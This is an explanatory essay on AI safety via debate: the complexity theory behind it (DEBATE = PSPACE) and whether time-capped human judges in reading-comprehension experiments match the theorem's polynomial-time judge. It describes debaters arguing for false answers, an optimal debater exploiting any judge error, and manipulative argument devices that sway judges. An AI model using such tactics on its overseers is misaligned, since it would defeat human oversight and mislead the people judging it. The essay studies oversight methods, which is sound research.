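# Time-limited human judges and the polynomial-time verifier of debate theory

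## What does debate theory claim about a limited judge?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems debate a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks the winner. The case for the method draws on a theorem from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. According to the theorem, a judge with limited computation can settle questions far beyond what that judge could work out alone, as long as two strong enough debaters argue them. Some experimenters have since given human judges a strict limit on reading time. Whether these people can stand in for the theorem's limited judge depends on what the theorem limits.

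Debate is one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can train and correct AI systems when reviewing the output properly would take more skill or time than anyone has. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. Such a project involves many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and a bad decision can go unnoticed. The agent might, for instance, compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished project directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the quantity of human feedback. People have to supervise ever more complex models with a comparatively small amount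 of it, and their time is usually among the most expensive resources involved.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, then picks a winner by following an instruction in ordinary language. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest choosing "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by going easy on the other. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

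The model is trained by debating a copy of itself on many questions, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The judge's verdicts determine its reward. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. When a question comes with more material than a person could take in, such as an enormous image, the debaters show the judge small pieces of it.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the running example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The full justification for an answer is a tree, in which each argument branches into all the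 possible replies to it. That tree is too big for anyone to read, but the debate follows only one branch. The paper compares this to Go, where the best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible games, yet an amateur can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and form a fair idea of which of them is stronger.

One branch is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters pick the strongest continuation at every fork. "AI Safety via Debate" therefore rests its proposal on what it calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The theorem concerns an idealised version of the game in which the honest side can always win.

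### What a polynomial-time judge can do alone

To build that idealised version, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm called H. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out step by step. One can always write its input as a string of symbols, and the length of the input, n, is the number of symbols. For a whole number, the length is the number of digits, not its size. In binary, 1,024 has only eleven digits, and each further digit doubles the range of numbers one can write.

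An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the input length n. On an input of 100 symbols, an algorithm that needs n² steps finishes in 10,000 steps, and one that needs n³ finishes in a million. One that needs 2ⁿ takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, and each additional symbol doubles that number. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rule of thumb for what a computer can feasibly do. The definition restricts how fast the number of steps may grow as inputs get longer, without specifying any particular number of steps or seconds.

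P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on every input. Without debaters, the judge H answers a question q directly, outputting H(q) = 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The questions it can answer this way are the ones in P.

Now suppose that somebody hands the judge a proposed solution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to put together but only one look to check. NP is the class of questions with this property. If the answer is yes, some piece of evidence, called a "witness", will pass a polynomial-time check, and if the answer is no, nothing will. For example, the question might be whether a map of 50 countries can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are 3⁵⁰ colourings, about 7 × 10²³, which is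 far too many to try. But given one colouring, the judge only has to compare the colours on either side of each border. In symbols, the answer is yes when ∃x. H(q, x), which reads "there is an x such that H accepts q together with x".

In debate theory, the judge is the verifier and the debaters are the provers. A verifier is an algorithm with limited resources that checks claims from parties it has no reason to trust. Beame's lecture notes on interactive proofs point out that NP can be viewed as an exchange between an all-powerful prover that finds the witness and a polynomial-time verifier that checks it.

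Nobody has proved that finding solutions is harder than checking them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the claim that P is strictly smaller than NP as a conjecture, often regarded as the most fundamental one in theoretical computer science. The same uncertainty applies to the classes built on these two, so people who describe debate as taking a judge "beyond" polynomial time are assuming, as nearly all complexity theorists do, that the larger classes really are larger.

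### What an opponent adds

A lone prover can show the judge a witness for "yes", but has no comparable way to show that something holds in every one of an astronomical number of cases. Debate handles such claims by adding a second debater. Alice picks a statement x and tries to make the judge output 1. Bob sees x, then picks a reply y and tries to make the judge output 0. Alice can force a win exactly when ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), that is, when there is an x for which the judge accepts whatever y Bob picks.

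For example, in 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer studied the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula, which joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", has a shorter equivalent. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, a survey of Stockmeyer's work, recounts that neither this problem nor its negation appeared to fit into NP. A shorter formula is easy to write down, but confirming that it is equivalent seems to require comparing the two formulas under every setting of the variables, and 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ settings. In a debate, Alice writes down a shorter formula that she claims is equivalent. Bob writes down one setting on which he says the two formulas disagree, and the judge evaluates both formulas on that setting.

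A strong Bob spares the judge the enormous search that the "for all" seems to require. If any y refutes Alice, Bob finds it and plays it, so if the y he plays fails, no other y would have worked. The judge can therefore settle the claim for every y by checking the one Bob plays. This requires only that Bob wants to win and can find the move, not that he is honest.

Meyer and Stockmeyer's work on the formula problem led to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and has NP as its first level. The formula problem belongs to the second level, Σ₂P, which contains questions of the form "there is an x such that for all y". Each extra turn in a debate adds a quantifier and moves the class up one level, so a debate with a fixed number of turns n corresponds to ΣₙP. Irving and colleagues match familiar training methods to the lower levels. They match supervised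 learning, where people provide the right answers, to P, reinforcement learning, where people only score what a single agent produces, to NP, and two-round games between agents to Σ₂P. The usual conjecture is that the levels differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Theorem 1

Suppose next that the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, n, up to some polynomial in n. This takes debate past the classes it reaches with any fixed number of turns, to the class PSPACE. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can decide with an amount of memory that grows polynomially in n, however long the computation takes. Even a machine with only 100 bits of memory, which can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, could run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeated itself. Irving and colleagues' examples include perfect play in a game with a limited number of turns and the simulation of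 a physical process for exponentially many steps.

"AI Safety via Debate" shows in Theorem 1 that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. Optimal play means that each debater always makes the move that most helps it win.

Their proof takes two sentences, because most of the work lies in an older result, for which they cite Michael Sipser's textbook. By that result one can restate any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating quantifiers:

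∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here H is a polynomial-time algorithm and the number of x's grows polynomially with the length of q. The chain becomes a debate if Alice chooses the value of every x that has "there is" in front of it, Bob chooses the value of every x that has "for all", and H judges the outcome. If the chain is true, Alice has a winning move at each of her turns, whatever Bob has done so far. If it is false, its negation is true, and negation swaps "there is" and "for all" throughout the chain, so Bob has a winning move at each of his turns. The player whose side of the question is correct can therefore always force a win. *Computational Complexity* (Goldberg, 2022), a set of Oxford lecture slides, presents the standard version as a board game in which the board is a formula and two players, named ∃ and ∀, take turns setting its variables to true or false.

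*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) shows how a computation of astronomical length can fit into a debate of moderate length, using a halving argument adapted from earlier work by Walter Savitch. A configuration is a full snapshot of a machine at one moment. A machine that uses S cells of memory has at most c^S configurations, for some constant c. If a run returns to an earlier configuration, the steps in between can be cut, so a machine that can reach "yes" at all can do so within c^S steps.

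Alice claims that it does, and writes down the configuration that she says the machine reaches halfway through the run. Bob chooses which half to dispute. Alice writes down the configuration midway through that half, Bob chooses again, and so on, halving the disputed stretch each time. After a number of exchanges proportional to S (about 100 for a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps), only one step remains in dispute, and the judge checks whether the machine's rules lead from one configuration to the next. Each configuration takes about S symbols to write, so the whole procedure takes time proportional to S², which is polynomial whenever S is.

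Conversely, a debate before a polynomial-time judge can decide only problems in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work through the tree of all possible debates one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. Irving and colleagues therefore summarise the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

In a 1981 paper, Chandra and colleagues studied a theoretical machine that alternates between two kinds of state. From an existential state it accepts if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, and from a universal state it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that an alternating machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. Fortnow describes this as a game in which two players take turns writing down bits and a fixed polynomial-time judge looks at the bits and picks the winner, which is very nearly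 the debate game. Li and colleagues also credit the 1981 paper with the idea of unbounded provers who convince a polynomial-time verifier. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to use a person as the judge and trained models as the players.

In the theorem, "one can choose a polynomial-time judge" means that a suitable judge exists for each problem, such as a prime-tester for questions about primes or a scorekeeper for Go. Running in polynomial time is not enough, because the judge must also apply the right rule for the problem. An algorithm that always sides with Alice is very fast, for example, but debates before it are worthless.

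### One prover or two

Theorem 1 is easy to confuse with a more famous result about PSPACE. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* (IP stands for interactive proof) that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE claim with one prover and no opponent. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had an interactive proof for counting problems on 13 December 1989, and Shamir had the full result on 26 December.

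Random questions replace the opponent who would look for flaws in the prover's claims. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, describe the method as a randomised version of the midpoint game. The prover's claims about paths through the computation become claims about the values of polynomials in arithmetic modulo a large prime p. At each stage the verifier picks a random point and asks for the value there. Two different straight lines cross at one point at most, so a prover who has put forward a false line survives the question with probability at most 1/p, which the verifier can make as small as it likes by choosing a larger p.

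Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why a human judge needs two competing provers rather than one. The random check works only for tasks with a precise mathematical definition. In training an AI system to follow human intentions, the main feedback comes from people, so the theory has to model a person as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers one small question at a time. IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult such an oracle. In Barrington and Maciel's method, for example, the verifier's random points almost never correspond to an actual state of the computation. An algebraic formula still has a value at such points, but a person has no opinion about them. Two competing provers avoid this difficulty by narrowing the dispute to an ordinary question that a person can answer. The opponent's quality therefore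 matters in a way that it does not in Shamir's theorem.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate Theorem 1 with the problem of counting the primes up to 2ⁿ. Testing one number for primality takes polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and even the best exact counting method they cite takes about √(2ⁿ) steps. Suppose n = 10 and Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are actually 172.

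Alice now has to say how her 173 primes divide between the lower and upper halves of the range. There are 97 primes up to 512 and 75 in the upper half. If she gave both true figures, the judge would add them, get 172 and rule against her, so she has to give at least one false figure. Suppose she gives 97 for the lower half and 76 for the upper. Bob knows the true counts and disputes the upper half, so Alice has to split it. There are 135 primes up to 768, so the stretch from 513 to 768 holds 135 − 97 = 38 of them and the stretch from 769 to 1,024 holds 172 − 135 = 37. Alice claims 38 for each stretch, and Bob disputes the second.

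It continues like this, because a false total cannot be the sum of two true parts. One way for the debate to run is this:

| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769–1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 897–1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 961–1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 993–1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 993–1,008 | 2 | 1 |
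| 7 | 1,001–1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,001–1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,001–1,002 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, only 1,001 remains, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 7 × 143 = 1,001, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had hidden the surplus in other halves, the debate would have ended on a different number, but her count for that number would still have been wrong. If she had said 172 at the start and split it truthfully, she would have been right about any range Bob disputed, including the final single number.

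In the debate, the judge does ten additions and one primality test, while a judge who counts unaided does 1,024 tests. The final test is quick for numbers this small, since any composite number up to 1,024 has a prime factor no larger than 31, and there are only eleven primes to try. The saving is only a convenience at this size, but every extra binary digit adds one addition to the judge's work in the debate and doubles the number of tests without it. At n = 100, the judge in the debate does a hundred additions and one test, on numbers of up to about thirty decimal digits, while a judge counting directly does about 1.3 × 10³⁰ tests.

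The debate spares the judge the work of counting primes, but the debaters still have to do it. Alice could not have placed her false prime so carefully, and Bob could not have found it each time, without knowing how many primes each range contains.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in theory, the strength of a supervised system need not be limited to what its supervisor can check alone. The limits could come instead from the capacity of the models and people's ability to train them. For future work, they call for richer theoretical models and name two simplifications in their own, a judge who is limited but makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computational power.

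For a human judge to stand in for H, four of the theorem's assumptions would have to hold at least roughly.

1. The judge's time grows with the input. H may take more steps on a longer question, as many as its polynomial allows. In the prime debate this means ten additions for a range of 2¹⁰ and twenty for a range of 2²⁰. A judge who could never do more than ten additions would be adequate for the first range and useless for the second, without ever having been slow. A cap in seconds or minutes, such as human judges have faced in reading-time experiments, is on its face a limit of another sort.

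2. The judge can read the transcript, the full record of what the debaters said. The formula H(q, x₀, x₁, …) gives the judge the question and every move as input. Because there are polynomially many moves of polynomial length, a polynomial-time judge has enough time to read them all. The judge in the prime debate needs Alice's figures at each split, or an inconsistent pair such as 97 and 75 could slip through under a total of 173. H does not have to look at everything, but it can look at whatever it needs.

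3. The judge makes no errors. H is a fixed function that gives the right output for every transcript the debaters could produce, including the strange ones. This is a stronger demand than being right most of the time. The quantifier "there is an x" ranges over all possible statements, and if some statement would trip the judge up, an Alice who plays optimally will find it and use it. A rare mistake, in other words, does not stay rare once a capable debater is looking for it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the gap when they discuss people's tendency to judge arguments by what they already believe. They infer from the PSPACE result that there is some threshold of judging ability above which the capacity of the debaters is practically the only limit, and they leave open whether humans are above it.

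4. The debaters have unlimited computation and play optimally. Theorem 1 places no bound on how long Alice and Bob may think, and later theorists have had to design different protocols for debaters with limited computation. The prime debate shows how little slack there is. At the fifth split Alice divided her 11 primes into 5 for the range from 961 to 992, which is correct, and 6 for the range from 993 to 1,024, which is not. Had Bob disputed the lower of those two ranges, Alice could have told the truth from then on, and a judge who made no mistake anywhere would have upheld a total of 173.

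## What did the experiments that capped reading time actually limit?

Irving and colleagues suggested giving the judge less time than the debaters when they first proposed debate in 2018. No AI system could argue well in ordinary language then, so they looked for ways to test debate with people. They proposed debates between humans in fields where "experts have much more time than the judge", have a lot of outside information to draw on, or have expertise that the judge lacks. Each of these gives the debaters an advantage over the judge without requiring superhuman debaters. For experiments with hidden images, they describe the same approach as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

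The remark about time comes from a discussion of whether people's judgement is sophisticated enough to get honest answers from debaters, and it isn't part of the argument for Theorem 1. It is about one party having much more time than another, as when experts spend a month on a question and a judge spends a day on it, and neither needs to have a time limit.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned the suggestion into a research programme in which people play both the debaters and the judge. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. They list nine criteria for a good task, some of them optional. For example, the experimenters must know the true answer, the judge must not, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check. A complete proof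 of the answer must be too long for the debate, or one side could write it out.

None of the nine criteria calls for a time-limited judge. The paper describes a short time limit on debaters as something that would spoil an experiment. If a judge gives each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details of a hidden picture as possible, the liar will probably struggle, because people find it hard to make up details quickly. The honest debater would then win for a reason that might not apply to an AI debater.

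### Ninety seconds with a 5,000-word story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) strictly limited judges' time in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They took their questions from a draft of QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They kept two options for each question, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Either at least three out of five people answering under a time limit had chosen that wrong option, or more than half of the people who had read the whole story had named it the best distractor.

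Fourteen experienced freelance writers played the debaters, with the full story in front of them. For one option per question, each writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and chose one to three snippets (quotations from the story) of up to 250 characters each. One question asked what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si. One writer argued for the right answer, that Si had no idea people would treat him as a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and another argued for his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their option, and the bonus was five times larger if that option was wrong. They did not reply to each other, which is why the title refers to a single turn.

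The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Judges could read the question and its two answer options for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button that started a 90-second timer and displayed the story and any other material in that condition. When the timer ran out, the story and other material disappeared, and judges had another 30 seconds to choose an answer. The experimenters counted a missing answer as wrong.

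Judges answered questions in three conditions. In the first, the judge was unaided and had only the story. In the second, the judge also had the debaters' snippets for both options, and clicking a snippet scrolled to it in the story and highlighted it. In the third, the judge had the story, the snippets and the debaters' arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge saw the same question in more than one condition.

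The snippets helped judges, but the arguments did not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, split by who had found the wrong option tempting, and the judges' median time. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge had | Both timed and full readers tempted | Timed readers only | Full readers only | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 54 seconds |
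| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 57 seconds |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the group of questions. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect, and warn that this may be specific to their set-up, particularly because neither side could respond to the other.

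The results of a follow-up survey, which 91 judges completed, are consistent with this. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who said they did not, whereas reading the arguments made no significant difference. Twenty-one judges had decided to ignore the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges also seemed to respond to the amount of text and evidence presented for an option. Every ten additional words in an argument raised the rate at which judges chose the option it supported by about 1.2 percentage points, and every additional snippet raised it by 4.2 points, or by 2.8 if there were no arguments.

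### Why there was a clock at all

According to the method section of the single-turn paper, the experimenters gave judges only 90 seconds so that they could not simply read the story and find the answer themselves. The experimenters wanted to study questions that a person cannot readily check. They mention two sources of such questions: dense technical text that takes expertise to understand, and long text in which anyone could find the answer given enough time. They chose long text and used the cap to keep judges from having enough time.

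This is a good practical reason, because a debate experiment is pointless if the judge can settle the question without the debate. The reason has nothing to do with complexity theory, though. The paper credits Irving and colleagues with the idea of weighing competing explanations, but it never mentions polynomial time, verifiers or PSPACE. Its authors say that the time limit makes the task more artificial than they would like, and they don't treat it as a valuable part of the design.

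For the design to work, the cap had to be too short for reading the story but long enough for reading the debate. In a much later experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) discarded the verdicts of judges who had gone through a debate at more than 400 words a minute. At that benchmark speed, a 5,000-word story takes twelve and a half minutes, and 90 seconds is enough for 600 words, or about an eighth of the story.

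The debate is much shorter than the story. Two arguments of 500 characters and six snippets of 250 come to at most 2,500 characters, or a little over 400 words, which a reader at the same speed would finish in just over a minute. Parrish and colleagues limited the length of arguments and snippets partly so that judges could get through the arguments in time, but the story was still far too long for the cap. Even for the debate the fit was tight, because a slower reader, at 250 words a minute, would need about 100 seconds for the longest debates.

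### Was the 90-second cap binding?

A cap on reading time is binding if it changes what judges do or how accurate they are. Most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up, and the median time was 57 seconds when snippets and arguments were on the screen. The cap therefore did not cut the typical judge off while reading.

These judges did not necessarily have all the time they could use. They earned $0.15 per task plus $0.40 per correct answer, a structure the experimenters chose to discourage guessing. At 65% accuracy, this averages $0.41 per task. If another task is always waiting, a judge who takes 60 seconds per task makes $24.60 an hour, and one who takes 90 seconds makes $16.40. The slower judge would have to be right 116% of the time to earn as much, or 103% if both first spend an additional 20 seconds reading the question. Judges who cared about their hourly pay therefore had a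 reason to hurry regardless of the time limit, so an early answer might reflect the pay as much as a lack of anything left to read.

Parrish and colleagues also checked whether slower judges did better, and found no correlation between a worker's average time and average accuracy, but this compares different people. Some workers are presumably quick because they read well or are good at guessing which words to search for, so there could be no correlation across workers even if each of them would be more accurate with another minute.

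The pilot is better evidence because the experimenters varied the cap. A separate, smaller pool of workers judged the arguments in three rounds while the writers were still working, with five judges for each question. The first round had a cap of 60 seconds. Several judges who were given arguments to read complained that this was too short, so half of the second round had 90 seconds instead, which raised accuracy only very slightly. In the third round, half of the questions had 90 seconds and half had 120.

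The paper gives two accounts of the outcome that do not quite match. According to the main text, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made virtually no difference to performance, and people were if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. Appendix F, which reports the pilot in more detail, says that accuracy increased with longer limits, especially for judges who had only the story. In both accounts, the effects were small and time was probably not what held back the judges who had arguments. It remains unclear whether going from 90 to 120 seconds raised accuracy, lowered it or had no effect.

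The shortest and longest caps are also hard to compare because no round included both. Between rounds, the writers received feedback on which of their arguments had worked, and the judges got more practice. Comparing 60 seconds with 120 therefore also means comparing different arguments and judges with different amounts of practice. Parrish and colleagues also suggest that 120 seconds may still be so short that people rush as much as they do at 60, though they think this less likely.

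The evidence suggests that 90 seconds gave most judges roughly enough time to read the debate. The caps were also meant to keep judges from reading the story, and all three were far below the twelve minutes or so that it takes to read. Flat accuracy between one minute and two therefore doesn't show what would happen with fifteen. The fact that judges finished early doesn't show this either, because a cap can change how judges work even if they never reach it. Someone who knows they have only 90 seconds will search the 5,000-word story for a likely word or look at the snippets instead of reading from the start, and may well finish in under a minute.

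The experiment had no condition in which judges could read the whole story without a time limit, which would have measured this effect directly. The recruitment test for pilot judges gives a rough idea. Workers read a 3,500-word passage and answered fifteen questions with four options each, and 77 of the 140 who completed the test scored above 85%. In the main experiment, unaided judges scored between 62.5% and 70.2% with only two options per question. The scores are not directly comparable, because the questions were different and the main experiment used wrong options chosen to be tempting. Still, it would be surprising if fifteen minutes with the story did not help. The 90-second cap very probably limited judges' access to the story, although it did not limit most judges' reading of the debate.

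### Five minutes per judgement

Debaters normally answer each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a second turn in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the stories, questions and arguments from the single-turn study and hired new writers to counter each argument, but they also changed the judges and the time cap.

The experimenters first hired 32 freelancers as judges and ran a pilot to learn how long people need. Each pilot judge made three judgements on a question. For the first, the judge had the opening arguments or snippets, and for the second, also the counter-arguments or their snippets. These two judgements had no time limit, and the judge could not see the story. For the third, the judge could look at the story for up to five minutes. The experimenters kept the 16 judges who did best on the third judgement.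 Their median times were 73 seconds for the first judgement, 56 for the second and 117 for the third.

They then set the cap for the main experiment at five minutes per judgement. That is roughly the sum of 101 seconds, within which three quarters of the first judgements were made, and 195 seconds, within which three quarters of the third were made. They said they wanted judges to have adequate time to consider all the arguments and snippets, even on the longer or harder questions. The earlier cap of 90 seconds had to be short enough to keep judges from reading the story, whereas this one had to be long enough that selected, careful judges would not run out of time. The paper still describes access to the story as time-limited, so the general purpose of having a cap did not change, but neither its main text nor its appendices connect the cap to complexity theory.

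In the main experiment, the judges always had the story and the snippets, but only sometimes the arguments. They answered on a seven-point slider whose middle option was to abstain. Under a "simple" bonus system, abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the experimenters had expected, so the experimenters introduced a second system with a threshold of 75%. The judges gave one answer after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments.

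| Bonus system and judgement | Correct without arguments | Correct with arguments | Wrong without arguments | Wrong with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | 74.8% | 72.8% | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| Simple, second | 74.8% | 72.2% | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| Encouraging abstention, first | 63.3% | 60.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Encouraging abstention, second | 66.7% | 64.7% | 13.7% | 13.3% |

The arguments again did not help. Judges were correct slightly less often with them in every row, but when abstentions were excluded, neither the arguments, the counter-arguments nor the bonus system had a significant effect on accuracy. Parrish and colleagues conclude that debate does not help with reading-comprehension questions like these, but say it may help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

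The result makes it harder to blame the earlier failure on haste. Judges had more than three times as long for each judgement, and arguments still did not help them. This does not show that time is irrelevant, because too much else changed along with the cap. The judges were freelancers selected for accuracy, they could abstain, and they were paid under a different system. Comparing the two studies' percentages therefore does not isolate the effect of the longer cap.

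It is also harder to tell whether the five-minute cap was binding, because the paper does not report how long judges took in the main experiment. The pilot suggests that few of them ran out of time for the debate, since three quarters of the selected judges finished within 195 seconds even with the story in front of them. Those judges had already read the arguments or snippets by then, so the experimenters added time for that. A five-minute cap does much less than a 90-second one to stop judges from reading the story. At 400 words a minute, a judge could read 2,000 words in five minutes, or 4,000 by using the full time for both judgements, which is most of the story. That would have left little time for the arguments, and since the median time in the pilot was about two minutes, it seems unlikely that many judges tried.

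### Timing in more recent debate studies

These two experiments are more than four years old, and several recent studies with human judges create the gap between judge and debaters in other ways. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two AI debaters with access to reference sources argued over claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges could question them over three rounds, and sessions averaged about eleven minutes. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) relied on the judges' lack of expertise. They were laypeople answering questions about unfamiliar scientific developments such as mirror-image molecules. Judges who read a debate on the question they had to answer went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%.

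These gains should not be credited to the absence of a 90-second timer, because the debaters were language models instead of freelance writers, the questions were of another kind, and the comparison was with the judges' own answers before the debate, not with judges who had quotations to go on. But the gains show that an experimenter can give debaters an advantage without rushing the judge. Carro and colleagues did use a clock in one part of their study, where small groups of judges discussed a debate after reading it and a coordinator ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. To keep judges' attention on the debate, they limited each turn to 100 words. They summarise the experiments on the QuALITY stories as short debates "without full information access", which refers to what the judges could see, not how fast they had to think.

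Liu and colleagues did the most to slow their judges down. Each judge read one six-turn debate about a detective story and had to wait a minimum time on each turn before moving on. They excluded 31 of the 400 participants for reading faster than 400 words a minute or for failing a check on the story. When one side used manipulative devices such as needless jargon or fallacious reasoning, the remaining 369 judges' verdicts still shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

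## Is a fixed number of seconds the same kind of limit as polynomial time?

In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with texts that were mostly about 5,000 words long. Polynomial time limits how fast the number of steps may grow as inputs get longer, so it concerns texts of every length.

Three hypothetical judges each get 90 seconds for a text of 5,000 words, but their budgets depend differently on the text's length, n. The constant judge always gets 90 seconds. The linear judge gets 18 milliseconds per word, and the quadratic judge's budget grows in proportion to n². The table shows each budget and the share of the text that a judge could read in that time at 400 words a minute.

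| Length of text | Constant judge | Linear judge | Quadratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 words | 90 seconds (48%) | 22.5 seconds (12%) | 5.6 seconds (3%) |
| 5,000 words | 90 seconds (12%) | 90 seconds (12%) | 90 seconds (12%) |
| 10,000 words | 90 seconds (6%) | 3 minutes (12%) | 6 minutes (24%) |
| 50,000 words | 90 seconds (1.2%) | 15 minutes (12%) | 2.5 hours (all of it) |
| 500,000 words | 90 seconds (0.12%) | 2.5 hours (12%) | 250 hours (all of it, 12 times) |

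At 5,000 words, nobody could tell the three judges apart. At half a million words, the constant judge has time to read only about one word in 800, while the quadratic judge has over ten days.

Strictly speaking, all three judges run in polynomial time, because a constant is a multiple of n⁰. A judge with a 90-second cap therefore runs in polynomial time, but Theorem 1 requires far more. Its judge must have enough time to apply the right rule to the whole debate, and a judge with a fixed time limit will run out of time while still reading a long enough question. When the answer depends on the whole input, even the judges in debate theory that read the least must look at more places as the input grows, though the number may grow only logarithmically.

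A human judge also doesn't need the cap to stay within polynomial time. Someone who reads at a steady 400 words a minute needs 12.5 minutes for 5,000 words and 125 minutes for 50,000, so reading time grows linearly. If this reader also compares every paragraph with every other paragraph, the time grows with n², which is still polynomial. Without the timer, the judges in the reading experiment would still have been within the theorem's limit, and probably closer to the theorem's judge H, who has time to read everything that matters.

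Irving and colleagues discuss one kind of fixed limit, a cap on the length of the debate. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate may last only 100 moves. A losing player might delay defeat for longer than that. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should then be able to claim that 100 moves cannot settle the question, and prove it by surviving all 100. Under a fixed limit, the honest answer to some questions is "not settled". The judges in the single-turn experiment could not give that answer, but those in the two-turn experiment could abstain.

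### Any finite set of questions is easy

A more basic reason why no single cap could confirm or refute a claim about polynomial time is that every finite set of questions belongs to P, even if answering them took a century of computing. An algorithm can contain a table of the answers, so that it only has to find the right row. Because the table has finitely many rows, each of finite length, the search never takes more than some fixed number of steps. The definition of polynomial time does not count the size of the table or the work of filling it in. For the count of primes up to 1,024, the table has one entry, 172, and for the questions about stories, it is the experimenters' answer key.

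It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the questions in a single experiment are in P, because only a set of questions with no limit on their length can be outside P.

One can take this argument too far. In his 2013 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the same sort of table for nearly the opposite purpose. A machine with a stored reply for every conversation up to a given length could pass for a person in any conversation that short. But nobody could build it, because the number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible conversations of 300 symbols, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Aaronson's point is that philosophers who ask only what a machine could compute in principle miss this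 objection, which is about how the required resources grow.

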